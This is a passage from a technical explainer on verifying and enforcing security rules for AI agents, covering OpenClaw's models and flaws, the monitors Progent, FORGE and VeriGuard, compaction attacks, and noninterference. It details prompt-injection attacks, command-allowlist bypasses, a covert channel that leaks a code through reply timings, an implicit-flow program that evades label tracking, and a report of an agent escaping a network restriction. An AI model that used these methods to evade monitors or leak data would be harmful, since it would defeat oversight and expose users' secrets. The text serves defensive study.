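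A check is inconclusive when a possible violation depends on a custom function that the verifier can't translate into a formula. Suppose the mail assistant's builders write the fixed-reply rule in CEL and compare the two addresses with their own function. Without that function's definition, a solver could treat Dana's address and a stranger's as equal and report a violation that can't happen. Google's verifier marks such a case as inconclusive, and Google claims that every violation it reports is therefore real. But an inconclusive case may also be a real violation, for instance if the builders' function ignores part of the address. A team that deploys rules despite inconclusive results could therefore deploy a broken one.

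Users set how deeply the verifier checks nested data, such as lists within lists, because each further level takes more work. The verifier could miss a difference between two rules that appears only below that depth.

A CEL policy makes each decision separately, using the values it receives. The verifier could prove that a policy blocks sending whenever u = 1, but not that the harness sets u at every read, which the three-bit argument establishes.

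### OpenClaw's models

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It can run commands, browse the web and read files. A central program, the gateway, passes messages between the messaging services, the language model and the process that runs commands. The project started as Clawdbot in November 2025 and took its present name in January 2026.

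OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models that cover some of the riskiest parts of this design. It lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 deliberately faulty models that should fail.

| Subject | Claim | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A token or password keeps out attackers who have neither | 2 | 1 |
| Commands | A command runs only if it is on a list of permitted commands and, where the owner requires it, approved; nobody can reuse an approval | 2 | 2 |
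| Contact requests | Requests to message the agent expire, stay under a cap and do not pile up as duplicates | 6 | 6 |
| Group chats | Where the agent should respond only when mentioned, an unauthorised command can't get round this | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions | Private chats with different people stay separate if the owner has chosen a setting that isolates them | 3 | 3 |
| Incoming events | OpenClaw handles a message once even if the service delivers it twice | 4 | 4 |

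Each faulty model contains a realistic bug. In one, the program counts the waiting contact requests and adds a new one in separate steps, which can break the cap on requests. Suppose the cap is three and two requests are waiting when two more arrive at the same moment. If the program counts for both new requests before adding either, it finds room for each and ends up with four. TLC should find a run that exceeds the cap in this way. The correct model counts and adds in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

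OpenClaw states that the models don't prove the software secure in all respects and don't verify the full TypeScript code that people run. The results hold only for the states TLC explored, and some also require the owner to have installed and configured the software correctly. The project calls the models a regression suite, which is fair because they mainly guard against known kinds of bug.

Outsiders can't currently repeat the checks. In July 2026, OpenClaw reported that the page holding the models had become unreachable, and by October the project had withdrawn its instructions for running them. Anyone comparing the claims with OpenClaw's vulnerabilities therefore has to rely on the claims' published wording.

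### OpenClaw's vulnerabilities in 2026

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system they affect. The gateway accounts for 121, the code that receives messages for 119, the check on commands for 77 and the code that dispatches tool calls for 69. Together, these make up 386 advisories, or 82%, in parts that at least one published claim addresses. The other 84 concern parts that no claim mentions, such as plugins and the containers meant to confine the agent's tools. The models therefore address the parts where most of the flaws were found, but many of those flaws involved details that the claims assume to be correct.

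For example, the claim about commands is that one runs only if it is on the permitted list. But OpenClaw decided whether a command was on the list by analysing its text, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe several ways to fool that analysis. An attacker could split a command across lines, or use BusyBox, a single program that contains many others. GNU tools, which are standard on Linux, also accept abbreviated option names, so a filter that looks for the full name of a dangerous option misses the short form. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, records another bypass, fixed in February, that used wrappers (programs that start other programs). If a model represents "on the list" only as a yes-or-no variable, its check passes even though all of these attacks work.

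According to the gateway claim, a token or password blocks attackers who have neither. Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 that leaked the token to an attacker if the victim clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then use the victim's browser to reach the gateway even if it was open only to programs on the same computer. This flaw doesn't contradict the claim as worded, because an attacker with a stolen token has a token. GCVE (2026) records that versions before 2026.2.13 compared one kind of token in a way open to a timing attack. In such an attack, the attacker typically measures how long the program takes to reject each guess and works out the secret from the differences. None of the published claims covers response times. GCVE also lists a flaw in versions before 2026.3.31 that let someone gain administrator rights through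 a trusted proxy, an intermediary server that confirms users' identities. This flaw falls outside the gateway claim, which concerns only tokens and passwords.

The claims about contact requests and sessions depend on OpenClaw correctly identifying who sent a message. Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the 119 advisories about incoming messages to one mistake in the code, which identified senders by details that users can change on the messaging service. If an attacker can impersonate Dana, a rule that separates Dana's session from everyone else's offers little protection.

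Some flaws were unrelated to any claim. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 security vulnerabilities resolved in AI assistant OpenClaw* reports flaws that let an attacker make OpenClaw send web requests or reach files outside the permitted folders. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill (a downloadable set of instructions for the agent) that delivered malware without going through the command check.

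The assumption that owners install and configure OpenClaw correctly is also often false. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of them open to known attacks that let an outsider run code. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyses 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. One post described an exposed gateway, disabled sandboxing and passwords stored as plain text in one installation. The study did not test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable. It concludes that the problems are recurring failures in how untrusted text, the model, tools and settings interact, rather than isolated bugs. Formal models that each cover one mechanism are unlikely to reveal such failures.

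The vulnerability totals are weak evidence of how well the models worked. stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw*, an automated listing, had recorded 638 vulnerabilities for 2026 by June, but OpenClaw's popularity attracted an unusual number of researchers, and nobody can count the bugs that the models prevented.

### When a passing check misleads

A check can pass because nothing ever tests the rule. "u = 1 implies p = 0" is true whenever u = 0, so if a slip in the description makes reading impossible, u stays 0 and the check passes without covering a single case that matters. To guard against this, builders can break the description on purpose and confirm that the checker notices. The no-send example has three details worth breaking:

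- If queuing no longer requires the tool, the run "read, queue" breaks the rule.
- If reading no longer takes the tool away, the same run breaks it.
- If reading no longer cancels a waiting message, "queue, read" breaks it.

A checker that passes any of these versions has a fault, or the description does.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, makes such tests a condition of every release of Antahkarana, an openly available agent harness. Its central invariant is that no action takes effect unless a control component has approved that specific action and issued a single-use token for it. A checker goes through all 291 reachable states of a small model. Soni also keeps three faulty versions of the model: one lets an action skip approval, one lets an agent keep acting after its supervisor has paused or stopped it, and one accepts the same token twice. The checker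 finds the shortest violation in each, in 4, 8 and 5 steps respectively, and a release fails if the checker stops finding them.

Broken models test the checker. Builders also need to know whether their tests of the running program reach the situations where the rule could fail. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, draws a distinction between an invariant that nobody has seen violated and one that the tests have covered. The case study is a simulated bank in which transfers must leave the total of all balances unchanged. Farchi asked ChatGPT what to check before calling this invariant covered, reviewed the answer and adopted its five obligations:

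1. Compare the total before and after every transfer.
2. Include both successful transfers and ones that fail for lack of funds, for each type of transfer.
3. Include different users and different accounts.
4. Follow scheduled transfers from the moment a user enters them, through the waiting period, to their execution.
5. Include at least one round with several transfers.

ChatGPT also wrote the program that measured coverage, which reported 100%. But that figure covers only the listed obligations, and none of them requires a transfer from an account to itself, which Farchi's specification doesn't forbid. If a program reads both balances before it writes either, transferring £50 from a £100 account to itself could leave £150 in the account. The proof that the total stays constant also misses this case, because it subtracts the amount from one account and adds it to a different one.

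For the no-send rule, a comparable list would include three runs: one where the assistant tries to send a message after reading untrusted mail and the harness blocks it, one where reading untrusted mail cancels a waiting message, and one where the assistant sends a message without having read any untrusted mail. Without the third run, a harness that never sends anything would meet every obligation.

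A bound can also be too small. In the version of the example with the grant step, the violation takes three steps, so a search limited to two steps finds no problem. In Soni's tests, a limit of seven steps would have missed the agent that kept acting after a pause. Small bounds are common in practice. Kolyakov and colleagues found explicit loop bounds in 54% of the checks they studied, and the median of the largest bound in each was two. Tools for checking code can add an unwinding assertion, which makes the check fail if a loop could run longer than the bound allows. All 24 projects used it, and in one project two checks failed for this reason.

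In a finite model like the three-bit one, builders can keep searching until no new states appear, which removes the limit on the length of runs. But the model may still be too small. A bug that needs three senders, for example, can't show up in a model with two. Induction can remove this limit on size too. Farchi's argument about the total applies to any number of accounts and any sequence of transfers between different accounts. Soni's result covers only the 291 states of a small model and leaves out the trained component that scores how risky an action is. Soni names inductive proofs as a next step.

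Even a thorough check loses its value if programmers change the code and nobody updates the model. In *clawdbot-formal-models*, vignesh07, who maintains OpenClaw's models, used a script to copy some definitions, such as which tools belong to which group, from OpenClaw's source code. An automatic comparison to flag changes in these definitions was only planned in January 2026, and in October the project still had no automatic link between the models and the main code. Even that comparison could have missed a change to the program's logic, since the script covered only lists of names.

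The published claims changed over the same period. In May, OpenClaw described private chats as isolated by default. By October, it described the default as a single session shared by all private messages. This default was meant for an agent with one owner, and the project expected anyone whose agent receives messages from several people to choose a stricter setting. The names of the checks stayed the same. The project may have changed the default or corrected its description. Because the models are offline, outsiders can't tell whether anyone updated them.

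Soni's remedy for drift is to replay recorded runs of the program through the model. If the program did something that the model doesn't allow, the release fails until someone corrects one or the other. For the mail assistant, a log that shows a read followed by a send would have no counterpart in the three-bit model, so the builders would learn either that the harness has a bug or that someone has added a way to send that the model lacks. The method depends on complete logs, because a message that leaves by a route nobody records can't be replayed. It also covers only what happened in the recorded runs. (A monitor that applies the rule while the assistant runs, which the next section covers, can stop the action itself.)

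There is little evidence yet that replay works. The model accepted all of the million runs Soni replayed, but these were artificial and constructed to be legal. It rejected the only illegal run, which was written by hand. Soni also reports that the core invariants held through six further releases while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But the core model had 291 states throughout, so rechecking it mostly confirmed that it hadn't changed. All of these results come from Soni's own tests, as the paper acknowledges.

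None of these remedies helps much if the rule is wrong. When Farchi had ChatGPT write the bank's operations in the formal language Z, the specification named a user and an account for each transfer but didn't require the account to belong to the user, so anyone could have taken money from anyone else. The proof still succeeded because theft leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found the omission only by reading the specification. Language models may make such errors often. AI4FM, a university research project, tested 30 language models on 205 TLA+ specifications and reported in March 2026 that the best got the meaning right in only 8.6% of cases. Newer models may do better.

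Builders can look for this kind of mistake by writing down harmful runs before they write the rule, and then checking that the rule forbids each one. Examples would be a user emptying a stranger's account at the bank, or the mail assistant's calendar tool from the earlier example sending an invitation after a read. The three-bit rule allows the second run because p records only messages that go through the sending tool. The builders would have to redefine p to cover anything that leaves the assistant.

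## Enforcing invariants while the application runs

A proof about the three-bit model protects the user only if the running harness refuses the actions that the model forbids. Builders usually enforce this with a reference monitor, a trusted component that allows or denies security-relevant actions. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three requirements for such a monitor: it must check every such action, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use them as a checklist for agent defences.

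### One tool call through the monitor

Suppose the mail assistant runs under the fixed-reply rule and the user asks it to answer Dana. The model outputs a call to the sending tool, with Dana's address and "Thursday at 10:00" as arguments. The harness parses the call and passes it to the monitor before sending anything. The monitor looks up the original sender's address in the harness's own record, not the model's output, and checks that it matches the recipient. It then checks that the text is on the list of eight times. Both checks succeed, so the harness runs the sending tool with exactly these arguments.

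If hidden instructions in the mail had led the model to output a stranger's address, the monitor would have blocked the tool call, and the harness would have given the model an error message instead of the tool's result. The monitor would have applied the same check to every retry.

The calendar tool that emails invitations would violate Anderson's first requirement if its calls skipped the monitor. An assistant that can edit files would violate the second if the list of times were in one of those files, because it could add the account number as a ninth entry. The third is easy to meet here, since the monitor needs only a few lines of code to compare two addresses and search a short list. A monitor that used a second language model to judge whether each reply looked safe would not meet it.

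### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor watches a single run and can intervene only by stopping it, the monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. The limit arises because the monitor's decision can depend only on the run so far, and stopping a run rules out every possible continuation. If a forbidden run could still continue in a permitted way at every point, the monitor cannot stop it without also blocking a permitted run.

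Both of the mail assistant's rules are safety properties. A run breaks the no-send rule at the first send after an untrusted read, and the monitor can refuse that send. The monitor could also limit the number of mails per conversation or require the user's approval before each mail.

"The assistant eventually answers every meeting request" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come after any period of silence. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because the monitor can't stop time or write the reply itself.

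A monitor that observes only one run can't enforce noninterference itself, because violations show up only when two runs are compared. If the assistant offers the third time slot on a list, the monitor can't determine whether the choice depended on the account balance or the user's calendar. Builders can instead enforce a stricter safety property, for example that the assistant never looks up the account in a conversation where it answers mail. This prevents the leak but also forbids many harmless runs. Monitors that track labels, which a later section covers, also forbid some harmless runs to prevent leaks.

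A monitor in a harness is slightly more powerful than Schneider's because it can refuse one call and let the run continue. This makes the assistant more useful, but the monitor still observes only one run.

### Progent, FORGE and VeriGuard

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule. For example, a rule might allow the sending tool only if the recipient is Dana. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and can propose changes as the agent learns more.

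Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. It adopts the new policy automatically only if every call it allows is already allowed by the current policy. Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can't grow without it.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test of attacks on agents, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. These results therefore don't depend on the guarantee and mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the rules and expansions reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025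 model, as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a small independent test, described in a later section, an attack tailored to Progent did no better than the standard ones.

Rules about a single call can't express the no-send rule, because whether the assistant may send depends on what it has already read. (Progent would have to remove the sending tool through an update after the read.) Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph. An edge links each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the model outputs a call, FORGE treats the call as depending on everything in the text the model received. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The no-send rule takes three lines, given here in words:

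- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
- Deny an action if it sends mail and is tainted.

The second line applies repeatedly, so taint spreads through any number of steps. Evaluating Datalog rules always ends with a definite result. In a test with simulated airline customers, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a simple existing defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each action's arguments came from, cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

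FORGE did better at enforcing business rules on newer models. Palumbo and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, probably because the agent can learn from a refusal what to correct. Gemini's airline score fell slightly. These tasks contain no attacks, so the results show only that a monitor can help an honest agent follow rules.

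*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the policy itself before the agent runs. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with conditions it must meet. The model can ask the user about ambiguities, and generates tests. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each action the agent proposes.

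Miculicich and colleagues evaluated VeriGuard on ASB in October 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested it on hospital database access and restricted web tasks, and concluded that it makes agents substantially more trustworthy. The proof supports only part of that conclusion, because a language model wrote both the function and the conditions it was proved to satisfy.

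| | Progent | FORGE | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor checks | The name and arguments of each call | Each action and the events that may have influenced it | Each action, using a verified function |
| Who writes the rules | A language model, during the run; people can add fixed rules | People, or a language model whose translation people check, before the run | A language model, before the run |
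| What must be right, besides the monitor's code | The rules and any approvals | The rules and the record of events | The conditions and the function's inputs |

### Actions that bypass the monitor

FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action before it takes effect and on having accurate facts about events and their dependencies. FORGE intercepts actions at particular points in agent frameworks and in two common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection directly bypasses all of these points.

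AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded those, the attack success rate with FORGE and the repeated request was 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, because calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass the proxy.

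A restriction outside the monitor can fail too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on network access, which would have invalidated any guarantee that assumed the restriction held.

Missing information can also make a faulty run look correct afterwards. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) certify a run if its signed record is well formed and satisfies five invariants. One invariant is that no effect follows a refusal in the same branch of the run. In their example, an agent that looks up share prices tries to place an order, and the monitor refuses. Validation fails if the record then contains a trade. But if the trade happens and is never recorded, the record still satisfies the invariant, and Rhodes and Kang classify the problem as a failure to keep a complete record.

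Another invariant requires each declared input to match the version saved for replaying the run, but it doesn't cover undeclared inputs. Suppose the mail assistant chooses a time using a calendar that its builders forgot to declare. Every declared input matches, so the run gets its certificate, but replaying it after the calendar has changed could produce a different reply.

Rhodes and Kang handle this case by assuming that builders declare every input. Their security theorem has a separate term, ε_dep, for the probability that this assumption fails, and stronger cryptography doesn't reduce it. They also recommend that only one component hold the credentials needed to change anything, which makes unrecorded actions harder. This restriction would not reveal the calendar that the builders forgot to declare, because reading a calendar changes nothing.

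### A source the invariants leave out

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Secure Formal Raising*, found a gap in their own invariants. They modeled an environment in which an AI system, the student, learns from teachers. A teacher can issue a permit for one tool call or one export of data. Drechsler and Plump proved six invariants, including that no tool call or export succeeds without a valid permit and that no export sends data marked confidential to a public destination. A program then explored 6,262 reachable states and about 72 million steps between them without finding a violation.

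But the same search found 21,708 tool calls and exports that the system had allowed without a confirmed source, because the rules required one only for policy changes. If a student with a permit reads a web page containing hidden instructions and follows them by proposing a tool call, the call passes because the student's identity, role and permit are all valid. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, since it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Proving the six invariants again for a larger model would not have exposed the problem, because none of them restricts the source of a tool call. Builders can look for such gaps by examining what a checker allows as well as the violations it reports.

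Drechsler and Plump's repair requires a confirmed source for tool calls and exports too. The software that supplies evidence to the monitor must report where the instruction behind each call came from. This is difficult when the assistant's model reads the user's request and a stranger's mail as one text. If the software wrongly confirms the stranger's instruction, the monitor lets the call through.

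### Permissions after the conversation is compressed

When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, many harnesses have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and it can mislead a monitor that derives its rules from the user's request. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026). Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message.

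To test the effect, Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive new rules for every request. Its usual integrations derive rules once per session, and with those the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 when the rules were updated. In one experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as a plain fact. After compaction reduces the conversation to a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but rules derived from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the rules. Progent enforced its rules correctly throughout, but when GPT-5.4-mini acted under rules derived from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

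Better summaries solve only part of the problem. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged hidden instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any method that sees only the text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that the method allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and p_A the probability for a forged one. Then

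p_L − p_A ≤ TV(L, A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two situations apart from the text. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they can always be distinguished. An attacker who imitates genuine notices perfectly makes it 0, so the method must allow forged accounts as often as genuine ones.

A summary can also lose a restriction. The summary omitted the attacker's account number in 410 banking cases, but 78 of the resulting policies still allowed the attacker's transfer, usually because they did not restrict the recipient.

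Fei and colleagues give the agent the summary but derive the rules only from the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the messages past compaction unchanged and in order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the monitor blocks all calls. In 40 AgentDojo runs with attacks, no attack succeeded when the agent read the summary. The agent completed up to 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. The tags don't help if the user pastes in a stranger's text or asks the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives.

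### Rules that depend on a language model

A monitor can apply its rules exactly and still allow what an attacker wants if the attacker can influence the model that writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to loosen its rules. Progent's solver detects any loosening, but whoever approves it has to recognise that the request came from an attacker, and with automatic approval nobody checks for this. In the rent experiment, Fei and colleagues found that an update added permission to pay the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions, even before any compaction.

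VeriGuard fixes its policy function before the run, but a language model supplies the function's arguments during the run. Suppose the function allows a reply only if the recipient's address equals the sender's. An attacker sends an email with hidden text claiming that the true sender's address is a different one. If the model gives the function that false address as the sender's, the function allows a reply to it. Nagini's proof remains valid because it does not cover whether the arguments are true.

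For this rule, ordinary code can copy the sender's address from the harness's record. Ordinary code is harder to use for a rule such as "send medical details only to the patient's doctor", because a person or program has to recognise medical details in free text. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model for this step because an agent's data is often unstructured and code alone would be too inflexible.

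FORGE's rules stay fixed during a run, so no incoming mail can change them. A language model may translate them from ordinary language before the run, and Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the requirements. But fixed rules can't adapt to a request nobody anticipated, and Palumbo and colleagues regard generating verified rules for each new task as an open problem.

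## Noninterference and what a proof of it must show

Noninterference restricts how the assistant's behaviour may change when a secret changes, whereas every rule in the last two sections restricts what the assistant does within one run, such as which address it writes to. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982, and researchers still build on their definition when they claim to prove that a system doesn't leak.

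### The definition

Take Dana as the observer. Divide the assistant's inputs into secret ones, which she must learn nothing about, and public ones, which may affect what she sees. Let O(s, p) be everything she observes when the secret inputs are s and the public inputs are p. The assistant satisfies noninterference for secrecy if

O(s, p) = O(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

For the mail assistant, s is the account records, and the public inputs p are the user's request, the mail and the calendar. The calendar has to affect the reply. The formula extends the earlier comparison of £200 and £9,000 to every pair of account records and every mail.

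For integrity, let u be the untrusted inputs, t the trusted ones, and T(u, t) the part of the result that outsiders must not influence. The requirement is

T(u, t) = T(u′, t) for all u, u′ and t.

The assistant fails if T is its replies, as explained earlier, but passes if T is the account records. None of its three tools can change those records, so they are the same at the end of the run whatever mail arrives.

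Goguen and Meseguer had in mind a machine that receives commands from several users. They compared a run with the same run after deleting the commands of every user who mustn't influence the observer. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes it, the machine is secure if

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

for every sequence of commands α and every command a. Here s₀ is the initial state, and a is a command that the observer, dom(a), enters at the end to see what comes back. The function purge does the deleting.

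This version can miss leaks of stored data. Deleting commands doesn't change a balance that was in the machine from the start, so an assistant that mails the stored balance to Dana would pass. Builders can catch such leaks by treating stored secrets as inputs, as the first formula does.

### Why one run is never enough evidence

Suppose the account holds £9,000. An assistant that uses the balance to choose between the third and fourth times, as in the earlier attack, then produces exactly the same run as one that always sends the third. Only the first assistant leaks information about the balance, so nobody could tell from this run alone whether the assistant that produced it is secure.

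In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider put this in general terms. An ordinary property, such as an invariant, is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the set of all runs the system can produce is one of those sets. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and a fairly simple one for a system without randomness, because two runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. But Schneider's monitors observe only one run.

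The difference also affects whether a proof about a design carries over to a program. Suppose the design allows the assistant to send any of the user's free times. Every run of a correct program is a run the design allows, so any invariant of the design holds for the program too. But the program could choose among the free times according to the balance, which would leak information about the balance while still following the design.

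Replacing the language model with an arbitrary choice of action made the no-send rule easy to prove, but because of the same problem, this method cannot rule out leaks. An arbitrary choice may depend on the account balance.

### Three bits per reply

The fixed-reply rule allows each reply to be sent at one of eight times, so its timing can carry three bits (2³ = 8), the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. If the account records include a four-digit code, an attacker needs about 13.3 bits to identify it, because there are 10,000 possible codes and log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. Five replies are enough, since their times can be combined in 8⁵ = 32,768 ways, whereas four replies allow only 8⁴ = 4,096.

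To read the code, the attacker numbers the times from 0 to 7 and sends five mails. Hidden text in the first asks the assistant to write the code in base eight with five digits and reply with the time whose number is the first digit. The second mail asks for the second digit, and so on. The code 7294 is 16176 in base eight, so the replies are times 1, 6, 1, 7 and 6. The attacker then computes

1 × 8⁴ + 6 × 8³ + 1 × 8² + 7 × 8 + 6 = 7294.

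Each of the five replies went to the person who wrote and contained a permitted time. The monitor checked them all and correctly allowed them because the invariant held in every state of every run, but the attacker still has the whole code.

The attack needs a model that follows the hidden text and converts the number correctly. If the model follows the text only some of the time, the attacker can repeat each question and take the most common answer.

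The rule is still useful. If the attacker sees only the contents of the replies, n replies can carry at most 3n bits, whereas an assistant free to write its own text could send the whole code in one email. After one reply, about 1,250 codes are still possible. But limiting each sender to one reply wouldn't help much, because the attacker could write from five addresses.

### Proving it step by step

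The definition covers runs of any length, so nobody can check it by going through every pair of runs. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem reduces the problem to conditions on single steps. Rushby's version relates two states if they look the same to a given observer, and places three conditions on that relation.

Take a simple assistant with no language model, in which ordinary code replies with the first listed time when the user is free. Its state consists of the balance, the calendar and the replies sent to Dana. Two states look the same to Dana if they agree on the calendar and the replies, whatever the balances are. The builders check three conditions:

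- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same, Dana sees the same output in both. This holds because both contain the same replies.
- **Local respect:** a step that mustn't influence Dana leaves the state looking as it did before. A deposit changes only the balance, so it passes.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same and the same step happens in both, the resulting states look the same. Replying passes because the code picks the time from the calendar alone.

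By induction, these conditions are enough to prove noninterference. A run with deposits and the same run without them start in the same state. If the next step is a deposit, only the first run takes it, and the two states still look the same to Dana by local respect. If it is any other step, both runs take it, and the states still look the same to her by step consistency. Output consistency then ensures that she sees the same output at the end of both runs.

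Now suppose the code chooses the third time if the balance is above £1,000 and the fourth otherwise. Step consistency then fails for the replying step, because a state with £200 and a state with £9,000 can look the same before it, but Dana's replies differ afterwards. The builders can see from the failed proof which step leaks information.

The builders have to choose the relation carefully. If they left out the calendar, step consistency would fail for the harmless assistant too, because two states could look the same but lead to different replies. The relation serves the same purpose as the extra condition in the three-bit proof.

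Experts have made mistakes with these theorems. Some policies let information reach an observer only through a trusted intermediary, such as an encryption device between a private network and a public one. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was wrong, and argues that a later unwinding theorem by Haigh and Young was also wrong. Because of this history, he used a program to check his own proof.

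### Two copies side by side

Builders can also turn noninterference into an invariant. They combine two copies of the assistant into one larger system, give both copies the same mail, request and calendar, and let the account records differ in any way. They then try to prove that Dana has received the same replies from both copies. This condition refers to a single state of the larger system, so the model checkers and solvers described earlier can handle it. For the assistant that chooses by balance, a solver might return balances of £1,000 and £1,001, together with the replying step, as a counterexample.

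The larger system can have as many states as the square of the original number. Three bits give 8 states, so a pair of copies can have up to 64, and a million states can become a trillion. The copies can also take different numbers of steps. If one makes an extra lookup because of its balance, comparing them after every step would reveal differences that Dana can't see, so the builders have to choose when to compare them, for example after each reply.

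An induction proof about the pair needs a condition linking the two copies, and the relation from the unwinding proof serves as that condition. The two methods therefore require much the same thinking. Using two copies is more convenient when builders already have a tool that checks invariants.

### Implicit flows and a stricter rule for one run

A monitor that observes one run can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference. The harness labels each piece of data and marks the account records as secret. It also marks anything computed from secret data as secret, and it blocks any secret data from being sent to Dana. This stops an assistant that copies the code into a mail.

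If an assistant sends "Thursday at 10:00" because a secret balance is high, labels on the data alone don't stop it. The text comes from a public list and carries no secret label, but the decision to send it depends on the balance, which makes this an implicit flow. To catch it, the harness also labels the point the program has reached. If a secret decided which branch the program took, everything the program does in that branch counts as secret, including sending a public text.

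Even this leaves a leak, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show with a trick that dates back to early work on information flow. In outline, an attacker gets the assistant to run this program:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send("Thursday at 10:00")
```

With £9,000 in the account, the third line sets tmp to False, and the harness labels tmp secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so rich stays True and keeps its public label, and the message goes out. With £200, the third line does nothing, the fourth sets rich to False, and no message goes out. The message therefore reveals whether the balance is above £1,000, yet the harness never labels rich secret. It labels an assignment only when the program carries it out, and with £9,000 the program skips the assignment to rich. Garby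 and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, a defence for agents that the next section describes.

LLMbda, the verified harness mentioned earlier, avoids this with a rule from older research that a program may not change public data inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret. Under this rule, the run with £9,000 stops at the third line. Garby and colleagues proved that a form of noninterference holds for every agent written in LLMbda's language, and a program checked every step of the proof.

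The drawback is that the harness stops some harmless runs. Suppose a program checks the balance and sends "Thursday at 10:00" whichever branch it takes. Dana learns nothing about the balance from the message, but the harness blocks it because it can't determine what would have happened in the other branch.

### What the common variants ignore

The program above stops if the balance is over £1,000 and otherwise finishes, so an attacker who can tell which happened learns one bit. Termination-insensitive noninterference ignores this leak because it requires the outputs to match only when both runs finish. Most practical systems that track labels prove this version, and one bit per run may be acceptable if the attacker gets only one run. CaMeL, however, ran inside an ordinary retry loop that no label covered, so an attacker could ask a new yes-or-no question on each attempt. Fourteen attempts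 would be enough to find the four-digit code, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384 exceeds the 10,000 possible codes.

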